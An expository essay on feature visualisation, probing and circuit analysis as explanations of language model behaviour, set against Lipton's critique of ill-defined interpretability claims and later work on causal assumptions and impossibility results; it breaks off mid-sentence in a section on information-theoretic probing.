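# Feature visualisation, probing and circuit analysis as explanations of language model behaviour: the evidence and Lipton's critique

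## What the three methods do and what an explanation would have to show

Interpretability research tries to explain how trained machine learning models arrive at their outputs. It is needed because nobody writes down the rules that a neural network follows. Developers instead design a training procedure that adjusts millions or billions of numerical parameters until the network performs well. Researchers use three prominent methods to try to recover the rules. Feature visualisation shows which inputs strongly activate a part of the network, probing reads information out of its internal states, and circuit analysis traces the components that produce a particular behaviour. Researchers now apply versions of all three to large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

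"Explain" can mean several things. Zachary Lipton, a critic of the field's vocabulary, distinguishes transparency, which is an understanding of how the model works, from post hoc explanation, which is useful information about a trained model that need not show how it works. Many researchers call the more ambitious part of the work mechanistic interpretability. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) reserve that name for research that examines a model's internals and also establishes cause and effect by intervening on them, so a probe on its own does not qualify.

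### Units, activations and the residual stream

A language model takes a text and gives a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If the text is "The key to the cabinet", a verb that comes next must be singular, such as "is", because the subject is "key". After "The keys to the cabinet", it must be plural, such as "are". The nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular in both, so a model that matched the verb to that noun would get the plural sentence wrong. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) uses sentence pairs of this kind to study small language models.

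The model computes probabilities from the text through a series of layers. It first turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers, and each layer then computes new numbers from the previous ones. A unit, or neuron, is one of these internal numbers. Its activation is its value on a given input, and the activations of a whole layer form a vector, written h below.

Most current language models are transformers, and their layers share an arrangement that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe as a communication channel. For every token the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream. Each layer takes this vector as input, computes something from it, and adds the result back in. The additions come from two sorts of component. Attention heads move information from one token's position to another's, while multilayer perceptrons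 (MLPs) transform the vector at each position separately. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the stream after layer ℓ is

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ),

where h′_ℓ is the stream after the attention heads of that layer have made their additions. If one writes this out from the first layer on, the stream at any depth turns out to be the original token vector plus everything that earlier components have added. A researcher can therefore single out one component's contribution and take it away. It also follows that word of the plural in "keys" can reach the position of "cabinet", where the model has to choose a verb, only by way of attention heads.

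Anyone with a copy of the model can print all of these values, but the printout explains very little. Pythia-1b, one of the models that Yao and colleagues studied, has 16 layers with 8,192 hidden MLP units each, so the five words "The key to the cabinet" produce about 655,000 hidden activations, and a page of text produces tens of millions. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, a paper on image classifiers, Alain and Bengio (2016) compare a picture of a lion with the same picture as raw code. The code holds no less information, but only the picture would help a person recognise the lion in time to escape. The individual activations may also be the wrong things to look at. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate the whole space of the residual stream and adjust the matrices that connect to it without changing the model's behaviour. The model would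 still write "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", for example, although every number in the stream would be different.

### The three procedures

Feature visualisation starts from a unit and looks for the input that excites it most. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, relate it to a practice in neuroscience, where experimenters search for the stimuli that make a brain cell fire strongly; another name for it is activation maximisation. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article on an image classifier, sets out the usual recipe. The researcher begins with an image x of random noise, computes the gradient of the unit's activation a(x) with respect to every pixel, moves the pixels a little way along that gradient, and repeats:

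x ← x + η ∇ₓa(x),

with η a small step size. The network's own parameters stay fixed throughout. Left to itself the climb tends to end in high-frequency noise that excites the unit but looks like nothing, so practitioners add a constraint (a regulariser). They may penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, shift and rotate the image slightly between steps, or search only among images that a second network, trained on real pictures, can generate. Each of these makes the result easier to recognise. The strongest constraints also make it harder to know whether a detail in the picture reflects the unit or the constraint.

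A simpler alternative is to run a large dataset through the network and collect the top-activating examples, the inputs on which the unit's activation is highest. This works directly on text, whereas gradient ascent does not, because it changes the input in small steps and no word is a small step away from "key". The drawback is that real examples contain both what causes the activation and whatever usually accompanies it. Suppose a unit's top examples are all sentences about keys, doors and books. The unit may respond to plural nouns or to a final "s", and it would take plurals without a final "s", such as "mice" and "children", to tell the two apart. Synthesising an input from scratch is meant to avoid this confusion.

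Probing begins with a property of the input that the researcher has already chosen. A probe is a small classifier that predicts the property from the network's activations. For subject number, one would collect sentences with singular and plural subjects, run them through the frozen model, and record the activation vector h at one layer and one position. The simplest probe then computes

y = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)),

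and reads y as the probability that the subject is plural. Fitting consists in choosing the weights w and the offset b that minimise the prediction error on labelled sentences, and the score that counts is accuracy on sentences outside the fitting set. Geometrically w is a direction in activation space, and the probe asks how far h lies along it. Alain and Bengio use the version for many classes, softmax(Wh + b); with two classes it reduces to the sigmoid, since only the difference between the two scores matters. They compare their probes to thermometers, which take a reading without disturbing what they measure. The comparison is fair as to disturbance, but a thermometer does not learn from the data it is reading. As Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, spells out, a probe's accuracy depends on the choice of classifier and on the probing dataset as well as on the model.

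Circuit analysis starts from a behaviour. Its vocabulary needs some care, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) separates the terms usefully: a component is a place where computation happens, such as an attention head; a feature is a variable that the activations represent; a circuit connects features through components. The researcher picks a number M that measures the behaviour, for example how much more probable the model makes "is" than "are", and then interferes with one component S at a time. The effect of S on an input x is

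s(x) = M(normal run) − M(run with S's activations replaced).

Ablation replaces a component's value with zero or with its average. Activation patching replaces it with the value the component takes on another input. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes a patching experiment as three forward passes: typically one on the original sentence, one on the altered sentence, and one on either sentence with some of the other's activations put in. Path patching does the same to a single connection between two components. An automatic search can then work backwards from the output through all the connections, drop each one whose effect falls below a chosen threshold, and keep the rest as the circuit. Researchers check the circuit by replacing everything outside it and measuring how closely the output matches the full model's, which is called the circuit's faithfulness.

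### Polysemantic units and sparse autoencoders

All three methods assume that a network has parts worth examining, but single units are often a poor choice. *Feature Visualization* shows a unit in an image classifier that responds to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars. Such a unit is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several seemingly unrelated things, and no short description fits it. A common hypothesis, called superposition, is that networks represent many more features than they have dimensions, so features have to share units.

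Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to undo the sharing. An SAE is a second, smaller network that rewrites an activation vector h as a sum of a few features drawn from a large learned dictionary. An encoder turns h into a list z of feature strengths, usually several times longer than h, and a decoder D turns z back into an approximation of h. Training minimises

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁, with z = E(h).

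The first term measures reconstruction error. The second, the sum of the absolute values in z, pushes most of the strengths to zero, and λ sets its weight relative to the first. The second term uses absolute values because a count of the non-zero entries, though a more direct measure of sparsity, has no useful gradient for training. The decoder's vectors normally have a fixed length. Otherwise the SAE could reduce the second term without making z sparser, by shrinking every strength and lengthening the vectors to match.

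Neither term depends on what a feature means or on what the model goes on to do with h. Researchers attach a label such as "plural subject" to an SAE feature afterwards, mostly by looking at its top-activating examples. An SAE therefore supplies new candidates for the three procedures to work on, but these may not be the parts that the model computes with.

### Four claims of rising strength

Findings from these methods may support claims of very different strength. The weakest claim is that a classifier can read some piece of information from the activations. A stronger claim is that the model uses that information, and a still stronger one is that researchers know the mechanism by which it does so. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes roughly the same progression in the field, from asking whether a network encodes a property, to whether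 a component causes a behaviour, to what algorithm links input and output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) sets a higher standard. It defines understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach other practical goals. This adds a fourth claim, that the explanation predicts what the model will do on inputs that were not used to find it.

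For the verb-agreement model, the readability claim is that the activations carry the number of the subject. The probe should be tested at "cabinet", where information about the subject must have come from an earlier position, because at "keys" it could just recognise the word. The sentences have to pair singular and plural subjects equally often with singular and plural second nouns, or the probe could score well by picking up the number of the second noun. The test sentences should also contain subjects that were not in the probe's training data, and the probe's accuracy has to beat a baseline. If all these conditions hold, a simple classifier can read the subject's number from the activations. A failed probe is weaker evidence that the number is absent, because a linear probe can miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form.

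None of this shows that the number of the subject has any effect on the verb. Belinkov treats this gap between probe and model as a main limitation of the method, and Barez and colleagues mention the possibility of information left over from earlier processing that no later layer touches. To show use, one has to change the information and watch the output. Yao and colleagues measure the output with an agreement gap,

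G = log p("is") − log p("are"),

which should be positive after "The key to the cabinet" and negative after "The keys to the cabinet". One could remove from h whatever lies along the probe's direction w and see whether G moves towards zero, or put in the value from the plural sentence and see whether G changes sign. The intervention should leave unrelated behaviour alone, since damage to the model in general would also shrink the gap. Even then both outcomes need careful reading. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out that a feature the model really uses can look dispensable under ablation when a redundant pathway takes over, and that a patch can change the answer through a route that is idle in normal running.

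Knowing the mechanism requires an account of its steps. According to Yao and colleagues, even a minimal agreement circuit must register and store the number of the subject, carry it to the position where the verb comes next, and favour the matching verb form. An explanation at this level would name the components that do each of these three jobs and show by path patching that the later ones depend on the earlier ones. It would also have to include a measure of how much of the behaviour these components account for. Yao and colleagues call a component necessary to the extent that replacing its activations by their average removes the gap, and sufficient to the extent that activations from the other sentence of the pair move the gap to that sentence's value. Suppose G is +3 for the singular sentence and −3 for the plural one. An average that brings G from +3 to 0 gives a necessity of 100 per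 cent. A swap that brings it to the same 0 gives a sufficiency of only 50 per cent, because the model has lost its preference for "is" without acquiring one for "are". Barez and colleagues instead call a circuit sufficient if it preserves the behaviour when everything outside it is replaced, so reports of a circuit's sufficiency in two papers can refer to different experiments.

An explanation that claims to predict new behaviour can be proved wrong. A circuit found on sentences like "The keys to the cabinet" might track the subject or the first noun, since both rules give the same verb on those sentences. The rules differ on "Next to the keys the cabinet", where the first noun calls for "are" and the subject for "is". Yao and colleagues run a similar test. They take a circuit found on one sentence type and measure its necessity and sufficiency on others, including sentences with relative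 clauses and sentences from Wikipedia. This shows whether the same components still matter, which is not quite the same as predicting the verb. A prediction would have to be recorded before the model runs and be more accurate than one made without looking inside the model. Anyone who knows English can predict the verb when the model follows English grammar, so an explanation of the mechanism is most useful if it can identify in advance the sentences where the model gets the verb wrong.

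## Lipton's argument that interpretability needs a definition

A paper could claim progress in making a model interpretable by showing that a probe can detect whether a subject is singular or plural, or by showing that a circuit predicts the model's mistakes, though these are very different findings. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) objected to this loose use of the term across machine learning. He wrote the paper for a workshop and revised it in 2018 for the magazines *ACM Queue* and *Communications of the ACM*.

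Lipton noticed that many papers called a model interpretable without defining the word. Either everyone agreed on a definition that nobody had written down, or the term was ill-defined and claims that used it had a "quasi-scientific character". After reading the literature, he concluded that the term was ill-defined, because papers gave different and sometimes conflicting accounts of why interpretability matters and which properties make a model interpretable.

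Variety alone is weak evidence, since researchers can agree on a concept and still measure it in many ways. Lipton had better evidence: people are interpretable under one common notion, because they can explain their decisions in words, but are black boxes under another, because nobody can follow the workings of their brains. The word must therefore cover at least two concepts. This also makes the dilemma less severe, because an ambiguous word still has meaning. Lipton went on to recommend that authors say which meaning they intend, which makes their claims testable.

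### Why anyone asks for an interpretation

To find the possible meanings, Lipton asked what people want from an interpretation. The usual measures of a supervised model, which learns to predict labels from labelled examples, use only its predictions and the correct labels. Someone who has seen such a score and still wants an interpretation presumably cares about something the score leaves out. If developers could easily write it as a formula, they would train the model on it directly. For example, an employer who screens applicants with a model wants productive staff and also ethical, lawful hiring choices, but no one knows how to write a function that measures ethics.

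Lipton found five such aims. Trust is the vaguest. If it means confidence that a model is accurate, a good test score is enough and an interpretation adds nothing. If it means willingness to hand over control, it matters which cases the model gets wrong. People lose little by relying on a model that errs only where they do too, but they need to supervise one that fails on cases they find easy. Researchers interested in causality use a model to generate hypotheses about the world, such as a link between smoking and lung cancer, which they can then test. Informativeness means helping a person make decisions, as when a diagnostic model shows a doctor similar past cases. Fair and ethical decisions matter to the people they affect, such as prisoners whose release depends on a prediction of whether they will reoffend. Lipton argued that an explanation is useful to these people only if it makes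 falsifiable claims and gives them a way to contest those claims.

The fifth aim, transferability, is that a model should keep working when conditions change. Lipton's example is a model by Caruana and colleagues that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. This matched the data, because asthmatic patients received more aggressive treatment and fewer of them died. An accuracy test on similar records could not have exposed a problem, because they would have shown the same pattern. But if a hospital used the model to decide who needed urgent care, asthmatic patients would receive less of the treatment that had kept them alive, and the pattern would no longer hold. Even a complete view of the model would have helped only someone with medical knowledge, because it would show that asthma lowers the predicted risk but not that the hospital's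 treatment is the reason. Barez and colleagues have a similar worry about current AI systems, which developers deploy without knowing how they will behave in unfamiliar situations.

### Transparency and post hoc explanation

Lipton sorted the proposed ways of making models interpretable into transparency and post hoc explanation. Transparency can apply to the model as a whole, to its parts or to the algorithm that trained it.

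Lipton called a whole model simulatable if a person could take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. Size can mean the size of the whole model or the number of steps in one prediction. A balanced decision tree with 20 levels of yes-or-no questions has about a million endpoints, far too many to survey, but a single prediction takes only 20 steps. Lipton granted that "reasonable" is subjective, but thought the limits of human cognition leave room to argue over only a few orders of magnitude. Language models fall outside any such range. Pythia-1b, which is small by current standards, needs close to a billion multiplications per token, so a person doing one per second would spend almost thirty years on each token.

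Decomposability is transparency at the level of a model's parts, meaning that every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. For example, a node in a decision tree might stand for "patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Lipton warned that such readings can be fragile even in a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. The weight between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy and weak immunity. Someone who reads that weight as the effect of the vaccine could get the direction wrong.

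Algorithmic transparency means understanding the training procedure. For a linear model, we can prove that training converges to a unique solution, even on data nobody has seen yet. Lipton pointed out that deep learning offers no such guarantee. This kind of transparency is separate from the other two, because a linear model with a million unlabelled inputs would have it in full and a reader could still not make sense of it.

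Lipton listed four kinds of post hoc explanation:

- Text explanations come from a second model that learns to put the first one's decisions into words. In one system the second model learned from explanations that human players of a game had given, so it could sound plausible without describing what the first model did.
- Visualisations include feature visualisation. Lipton described work by Mordvintsev and colleagues, who altered pictures by gradient steps to strengthen chosen units of an image classifier and saw dog faces appear all over them, probably because the training set contained many animals.
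- Local explanations say what the output depends on near one particular input. A saliency map, for instance, marks the pixels whose change would most affect the answer, but it may look very different after a change to a single pixel.
- Explanations by example point to the training cases that the model represents most similarly.

In the 2018 version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton also complained that researchers had discussed the form and appeal of text explanations and visualisations but had no rigorous standard for judging whether one was correct.

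Lipton concluded that linear models are not strictly more interpretable than deep networks. They do better on algorithmic transparency, but to match a deep network's accuracy they often need heavily engineered inputs that no longer mean much to a person. He also concluded that anyone who claims a model is interpretable must define the term. Authors who claim a form of transparency can show it directly, while those who offer a post hoc explanation should state its objective and give evidence that the explanation meets it. Lipton warned that transparency can conflict with other goals, as when a hospital picks a weaker model because doctors find it easier to accept. He also warned that post hoc explanations can mislead, especially if developers tune them to please their audience. He compared them to the explanations of admissions officials who attribute decisions to an applicant's "leadership"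 when the real reason is race or gender.

A year later, in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, Lipton (2017) argued that people who dismiss interpretability research because human decisions are opaque too had also failed to say which meaning of interpretability they had in mind. A linear model is interpretable in the sense that it is simple, but not in the sense that it explains what it depends on in the world, while roughly the reverse is true of a human expert. He also criticised researchers for invoking doctors' demands without asking doctors what they wanted.

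### The three methods in Lipton's scheme

Lipton classed feature visualisation as a post hoc explanation. He did not discuss probes, but they belong in the same category, since a probe on its own does not show how the model arrives at a verb. His closest example is the work of Mahendran and Vedaldi, who studied what information survives at various layers of an image classifier by reconstructing the original picture from the activations.

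Circuit analysis is harder to place because it fits both of Lipton's categories. It is post hoc in the ordinary sense, since researchers do it after training, on a model that nobody designed to be understood. But it aims to show how the model works part by part, which is decomposability, a form of transparency. The categories overlap because "post hoc" refers to when someone obtains an explanation, while "transparency" refers to what the explanation is about. Lipton acknowledged some overlap and called the division useful but not absolute. That was adequate in 2016, when the models that people called transparent were mostly simple by construction, but it doesn't clearly classify a method that tries to recover a mechanism from a finished deep network.

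Later papers classify the same methods differently. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) treats probes, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and causal interventions as post hoc, though it grants that interventions partly overcome the weaknesses of the other methods. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) puts mechanistic interpretability in its own category, separate from post hoc explanation and from models that are interpretable by design. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), researchers now often count probing as mechanistic too. Reclassifying a probe doesn't change what it found, so the label is a poor substitute for stating the finding.

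Decomposability also needs adjusting to fit circuits. Lipton asked for an explanation of every part of a model, whereas a circuit for verb agreement explains only one behaviour on some types of sentence. Anyone who claims partial transparency has to state the scope of the claim and give a measure, such as faithfulness, of how much of the behaviour the circuit accounts for.

A definition also has to say what counts as a part of the model. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) note that researchers use "feature" both for something inside the model, such as a direction in activation space, and for the property of the input that it represents. They also question the common assumption that a network has one true set of parts. An SAE with a larger dictionary may split one feature into several finer ones, and researchers have no principled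 way to choose between the two versions. Williams and colleagues suggest judging each set of parts by how well it supports prediction, intervention and causal understanding for the purpose at hand, just as biologists study cells for some purposes and organs for others. Lipton could accept this, because he asked only that each claim come with its own definition, not that one definition fit every use.

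Lipton limited the argument to supervised learning and wrote it before large language models were widely used. Their basic training is close to supervised learning, since each next token serves as the label for the text before it. Users, however, want correct code or honest answers, and accuracy in predicting text measures neither directly. The gap between the score and what people care about is therefore wider than in Lipton's examples, which strengthens his point about where the demand for interpretation comes from. His list of post hoc explanations fits language models less well. He described text explanations as the work of a second model, but a language model can explain its own answer using the same parameters that produced it, though the explanation may still be unfaithful. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that researchers have proposed several incompatible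 notions of faithfulness for the reasoning that language models write out.

### Tests, purposes and simpler models

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, defined interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a ...". The words "explain" and "understandable" are themselves hard to define, and they admitted that a formal definition of explanation remained elusive. Their larger contribution was an account of when people need explanations and how to test them. They argued that the need arises when the statement of a problem is incomplete, which is different from uncertainty. Engineers can quantify the error in an uncertain estimate of a missile's position, but they cannot list all the situations in which a complex system might fail. Doshi-Velez and Kim argued that nobody needs an explanation where mistakes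 have minor consequences, or where long experience has shown that a system works.

Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed tests at three levels. Application-grounded tests give the explanation to real users doing a real task, such as doctors making diagnoses, and measure whether they do it better. Human-grounded tests use simpler tasks and often lay people, who might predict the model's output from an explanation and an input. Functionally grounded tests involve no people and rely on a formal proxy, such as the model's sparsity.

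In a human-grounded test of feature visualisation, people could predict from the synthesised picture which other images will excite the unit. SAE training rewards sparsity, which is a proxy for interpretability. Doshi-Velez and Kim considered such a proxy most appropriate once other evidence, such as experiments with people, had validated it. Relying on sparsity alone is risky because a low average number of active features is not by itself evidence that anyone understands the model better.

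Few researchers seem to have taken this advice. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. It classed 77 per cent of the papers as proposing a new method, 11 per cent as giving a formal definition of an explainability objective, and 11 per cent as including a user study. The researchers checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 88 per cent of them. An error rate near 12 per cent could considerably distort the two 11 per cent figures, but it would not explain the gap between them and 77 per cent. They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, 44 per cent of whom said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Moshkovitz and colleagues mainly criticise methods presented as useful to somebody, and exempt research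 on model internals whose main goal is scientific understanding. This exemption could cover much circuit analysis, but not a paper that recommends its circuits for safety audits.

A more radical response is to do without the concept. Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, agrees that the word lacks a precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and adds that without an adequate account of the concept, nobody can tell whether a given technical property captures it. Krishnan argues that in many cases people want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justification or non-discrimination, and that it would be better to discuss that goal directly because there may be other ways to reach it. Krishnan also disputes the idea that a causal account of an algorithm justifies its output. Pedeferri's (2021) summary of the paper, also titled *Against Interpretability*, compares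 this to asking people why they gave an answer and hearing how their neurons fired. Krishnan stops short of a decisive case for abandoning the concept.

The point about justification is sound, and a circuit would be a poor answer to an applicant who asks why a bank refused a loan. It is a weaker objection to circuit analysis as research on language models, where the usual aim is to predict or change behaviour. Krishnan's advice to pursue the goal directly works well if one can test for the goal. A bank can compare how often it refuses applicants from different groups without examining the model's internals. Developers who want to know whether a language model will behave well in situations they have not thought of have no equivalent test, which is why they examine its internals. The advice still has some influence in practice. Barez and colleagues list a "pragmatic interpretability", directed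 at safety tasks, among the orientations of current research.

Rudin (2018), in *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High-Stakes Decisions*, also doubts that an all-purpose definition is possible, because what makes a model interpretable depends on the field. Rudin recommends models whose form is constrained from the start. One such model, a short list of rules, predicts that a defendant will be arrested again within two years if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences at any age. On data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, a proprietary system that uses more than 130 factors. Lipton held that rule lists are not inherently interpretable, because they can grow unwieldy. The two positions are compatible, since Rudin's list is short enough for anyone to work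 through by hand and so meets Lipton's strictest standard.

Rudin argues against explaining black boxes on the grounds that every such explanation must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that matched the original model completely would be equivalent to it, and no one would need the original. An explanation can even match a model's outputs and still misdescribe how it works. For example, if age and criminal record correlate with race, a rule that uses only race may imitate a model that uses only age and criminal record. A later version, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), specifies that "explanation" here means an understanding of how the model works, not how the world works.

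The argument holds for an explanation that is itself a second model, such as an SAE, whose reconstructions always differ somewhat from the activations they replace. It is weaker against a circuit, which consists of the model's own components. A partial description of a mechanism can omit a great deal and still be right about what it includes, as long as nobody presents it as complete. The recommendation is also hard to follow for language models. Moshkovitz and colleagues, who include Rudin, concede that large language models have no known interpretable-by-design form, so post hoc methods are often the only ones available.

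### "Mechanistic" and the assumptions behind causal claims

Lipton's problem also applies to the term "mechanistic interpretability", for which Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, found four meanings. The narrow technical meaning is research that discovers causal mechanisms leading from input to output through a network's internal representations, and the broad technical meaning is any description of a model's internals. The term can also refer to the work of a particular community, which grew up around AI safety and for years published mainly on blogs and forums, or to the whole field of interpretability. A probe without an intervention is therefore mechanistic in the broad technical sense but not in the narrow one.

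Chris Olah, who coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", wanted to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency maps, which were then the dominant method for image classifiers but were increasingly doubted. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that gradient-based attribution, which includes saliency maps, has since returned as a mechanistic tool. They also cite a popular guide that counted activation patching as mechanistic but did not count the model-editing paper it credited with the technique. The guide based this distinction on culture and "research taste", which readers could not use to check a claim.

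Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a stricter definition, which covers only explanations that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), this means an explanation must concern the network itself rather than the system around it, refer to real entities inside it, trace each step in a continuous chain of causes, and yield testable predictions. Neither an accurate probe nor a synthesised image supplies such a chain. A circuit might, if it runs from the input to the output, although many well-known findings cover only one step. Such a definition tells readers what an author claims to have found, but not whether the evidence supports the claim, which Lin and Liu (2026) address in *Position*, a paper on causal claims.

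Lin and Liu borrow a norm from econometrics, where researchers who claim a causal effect state the assumptions that allow them to infer it from their data. They call these identification assumptions and argue that every method in the field depends on some. Suppose a researcher patches one attention head's activation from the plural cabinet sentence into the singular one, and the model now assigns "are" a higher probability than "is". This shows that the head can change the verb. To conclude that the model normally carries the subject's number through this head alone, the researcher has to assume that the patch did not activate a pathway that is normally inactive, that no other component does the same job, and that the chosen measure captures agreement. Combining a probe with ablation requires assuming, among other things, that the ablation removes all the information about number and that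 this information sits in a small part of the network. SAE studies often assume that the dictionary matches the model's own features and that these do not break down into simpler ones.

Lin and Liu mainly object that authors report a validation score in place of such assumptions. High faithfulness shows that a circuit reproduces the behaviour under the test conditions, but it does not rule out another circuit doing equally well, which researchers have proved is possible in some settings. Lin and Liu therefore ask authors to state in the abstract whether a claim is causal and to name the strategy that supports it. They also ask that the paper list its assumptions in a numbered section, test each core assumption or say what would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

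To show that the norm is missing, Lin and Liu audited ten papers chosen from several strands of the field. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some assumptions in passing. None included what they counted as a falsifiability test. Five papers treated a validation score as causal support without distinguishing the two, and three did so in part. The two that made the distinction were both studies of how validation goes wrong. One person did all the coding, and Lin and Liu say that the sample is too small and selective to show how common the problem is.

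A second audit, in which two coders assessed 30 papers, again found no section on assumptions. This is weak evidence, because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, and an abstract would rarely mention such a section even if the paper had one. They judged that between 19 and 26 of the papers used a validation score in place of an identification argument, depending on how strictly one resolves their disagreements. They often disagreed. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.43 on this question and 0.26 on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions. The low second figure supports Lin and Liu in one respect, since readers ought to be able to tell whether a paper states its assumptions. It also makes the counts unreliable, so the logic of causal claims is a better basis for the case for disclosure.

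Lin and Liu consider the objection that interpretability is engineering, not causal science. They answer that the rule applies only to authors who use causal language, so a paper that merely describes what happened under an intervention can ignore it. Some authors would no doubt rephrase their abstracts and change nothing else, but even that would tell readers which kind of claim they were reading. Lin and Liu also foresee a harder problem, that lists of assumptions could become boilerplate. To prevent this, reviewers would have to insist on assumptions that could be false, such as the assumption that no second circuit explains the same behaviour.

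## What can be proved about the three methods

Lin and Liu's demand for stated assumptions is easiest to meet where someone has proved what a method can establish. Such results exist for all three methods. Most are negative, showing that the evidence a method collects fits several explanations equally well, so the explanation is not identifiable. Each result rests on its own assumptions, and some concern worst-case networks, which may differ from the networks people train.

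### Feature visualisation and the rest of the function

Feature visualisation synthesises an image that strongly activates a unit. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) asked how much this image reveals about the unit's activation on other inputs. They treated a unit as a function f that takes an input from [0,1]^d, such as d pixel values, and returns an activation between 0 and 1. The user is given the highest and lowest values of f, written f_max and f_min, and one input that produces each value. A decoder is any rule that uses this information to predict f(x) for every x. This set-up favours feature visualisation, since gradient ascent may miss the true maximum in practice.

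One decoder ignores the pictures and always predicts the midpoint, (f_min + f_max)/2. Because f always lies between f_min and f_max, this prediction is wrong by at most half the range. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for neural networks in general, no decoder can guarantee a smaller maximum error. For any f and any decoder, some function in the class shares the same four facts as f, and the decoder's prediction for that function is wrong by at least half the range at some input.

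Two functions of a single number between 0 and 1 show why. Let f rise slowly and then steeply, with f(x) = 0.1x up to x = 0.5 and f(x) = 1.9x − 0.9 after that. Let g rise steeply and then slowly, with g(x) = 1.9x up to x = 0.5 and g(x) = 0.1x + 0.9 after that. Both have their minimum of 0 at x = 0 and their maximum of 1 at x = 1, so the user receives the same four facts about each. But at x = 0.5, f is 0.05 and g is 0.95, and a decoder has to give one answer for both. An answer of 0.5 is off by 0.45 for each function, and any other answer is off by more for one of them. Moving the two middle values closer to 0 and 1 pushes the unavoidable error towards 0.5, which is half the range. The user also cannot tell whether the activation at x = 0.5 is nearer to the maximum or the minimum, and Geirhos and colleagues proved a general version of this too.

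They then asked how much a user would have to know about the function in advance for the four facts to be enough:

| What the user knows about the function | Can the user predict its value, exactly or within a small error? | Can the user tell whether the value is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No |
| It is a neural network that minimises the average error on some data | No | No |
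| It is no steeper than a known limit | No | Only if the limit is low |
| It consists of linear pieces | No | No |
| It only rises or only falls | No | No |
| It is convex (it curves upwards) | No | No |
| It is linear, apart from a constant, in several inputs | No | No |
| It is linear, apart from a constant, in one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

The entries omit some differences of degree. For convex functions the guaranteed error is only a quarter of the range. A limit on the slope helps if it is tight. A user who knew that the slope never exceeds 1 could rule out both f and g, because only the straight line from 0 to 1 would remain.

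The negative result for linear functions is perhaps the most surprising. If every input must stay between 0 and 1, the functions 0.95x₁ + 0.05(1 − x₂) and 0.05x₁ + 0.95(1 − x₂) are both lowest at (0, 1) and highest at (1, 0), but at (1, 1) the first is 0.95 and the second is 0.05. The maximising input therefore shows the sign of each weight but not its size. Geirhos and colleagues note that a regulariser in the search could remove this ambiguity for linear functions, so the result depends partly on how one searches for the maximum.

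The theorems do not settle what is true of trained networks. They concern the largest error at any input, and the average error can be much smaller. In the example, predicting a straight line from 0 to 1 gives an average error of about 0.23 for both f and g, compared with 0.36 for the midpoint rule, although neither rule has an error below 0.45 at x = 0.5. The row on networks that minimise an average error covers any function that best fits some dataset. The proof uses a dataset chosen to suit the counterexample, so the result may not hold for networks trained on photographs or English text.

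The counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn, and there are large families of them, but nobody knows how often ordinary training produces them. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the question open. They also point out that people have predicted better than chance which of two images excites a unit more. This is consistent with the theorems, because a person's guesses may happen to suit a particular unit, but for every such unit there is another with the same visualisation on which the same guesses fail. If training rarely produces that other unit, the failure matters little in practice. Experiments are therefore needed. In one by Geirhos and colleagues, an image classifier processed synthesised pictures along different paths from photographs, which suggests that the problem is not confined to artificial cases.

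The proofs assume inputs that vary continuously, like pixels but unlike words. The same reasoning still applies to the top-activating examples that researchers use with language models. Geirhos and colleagues argue that two simple functions can agree on their five or ten highest points and behave very differently even close to those points. A list of sentences that strongly activate a unit therefore doesn't establish how the unit responds to any other sentence, unless one knows something more about the unit.

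### How much information a probe can find

Probes face almost the opposite difficulty, because in principle the activations contain far too much. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, proposed that a probe should estimate the mutual information between a linguistic property T and a representation R,

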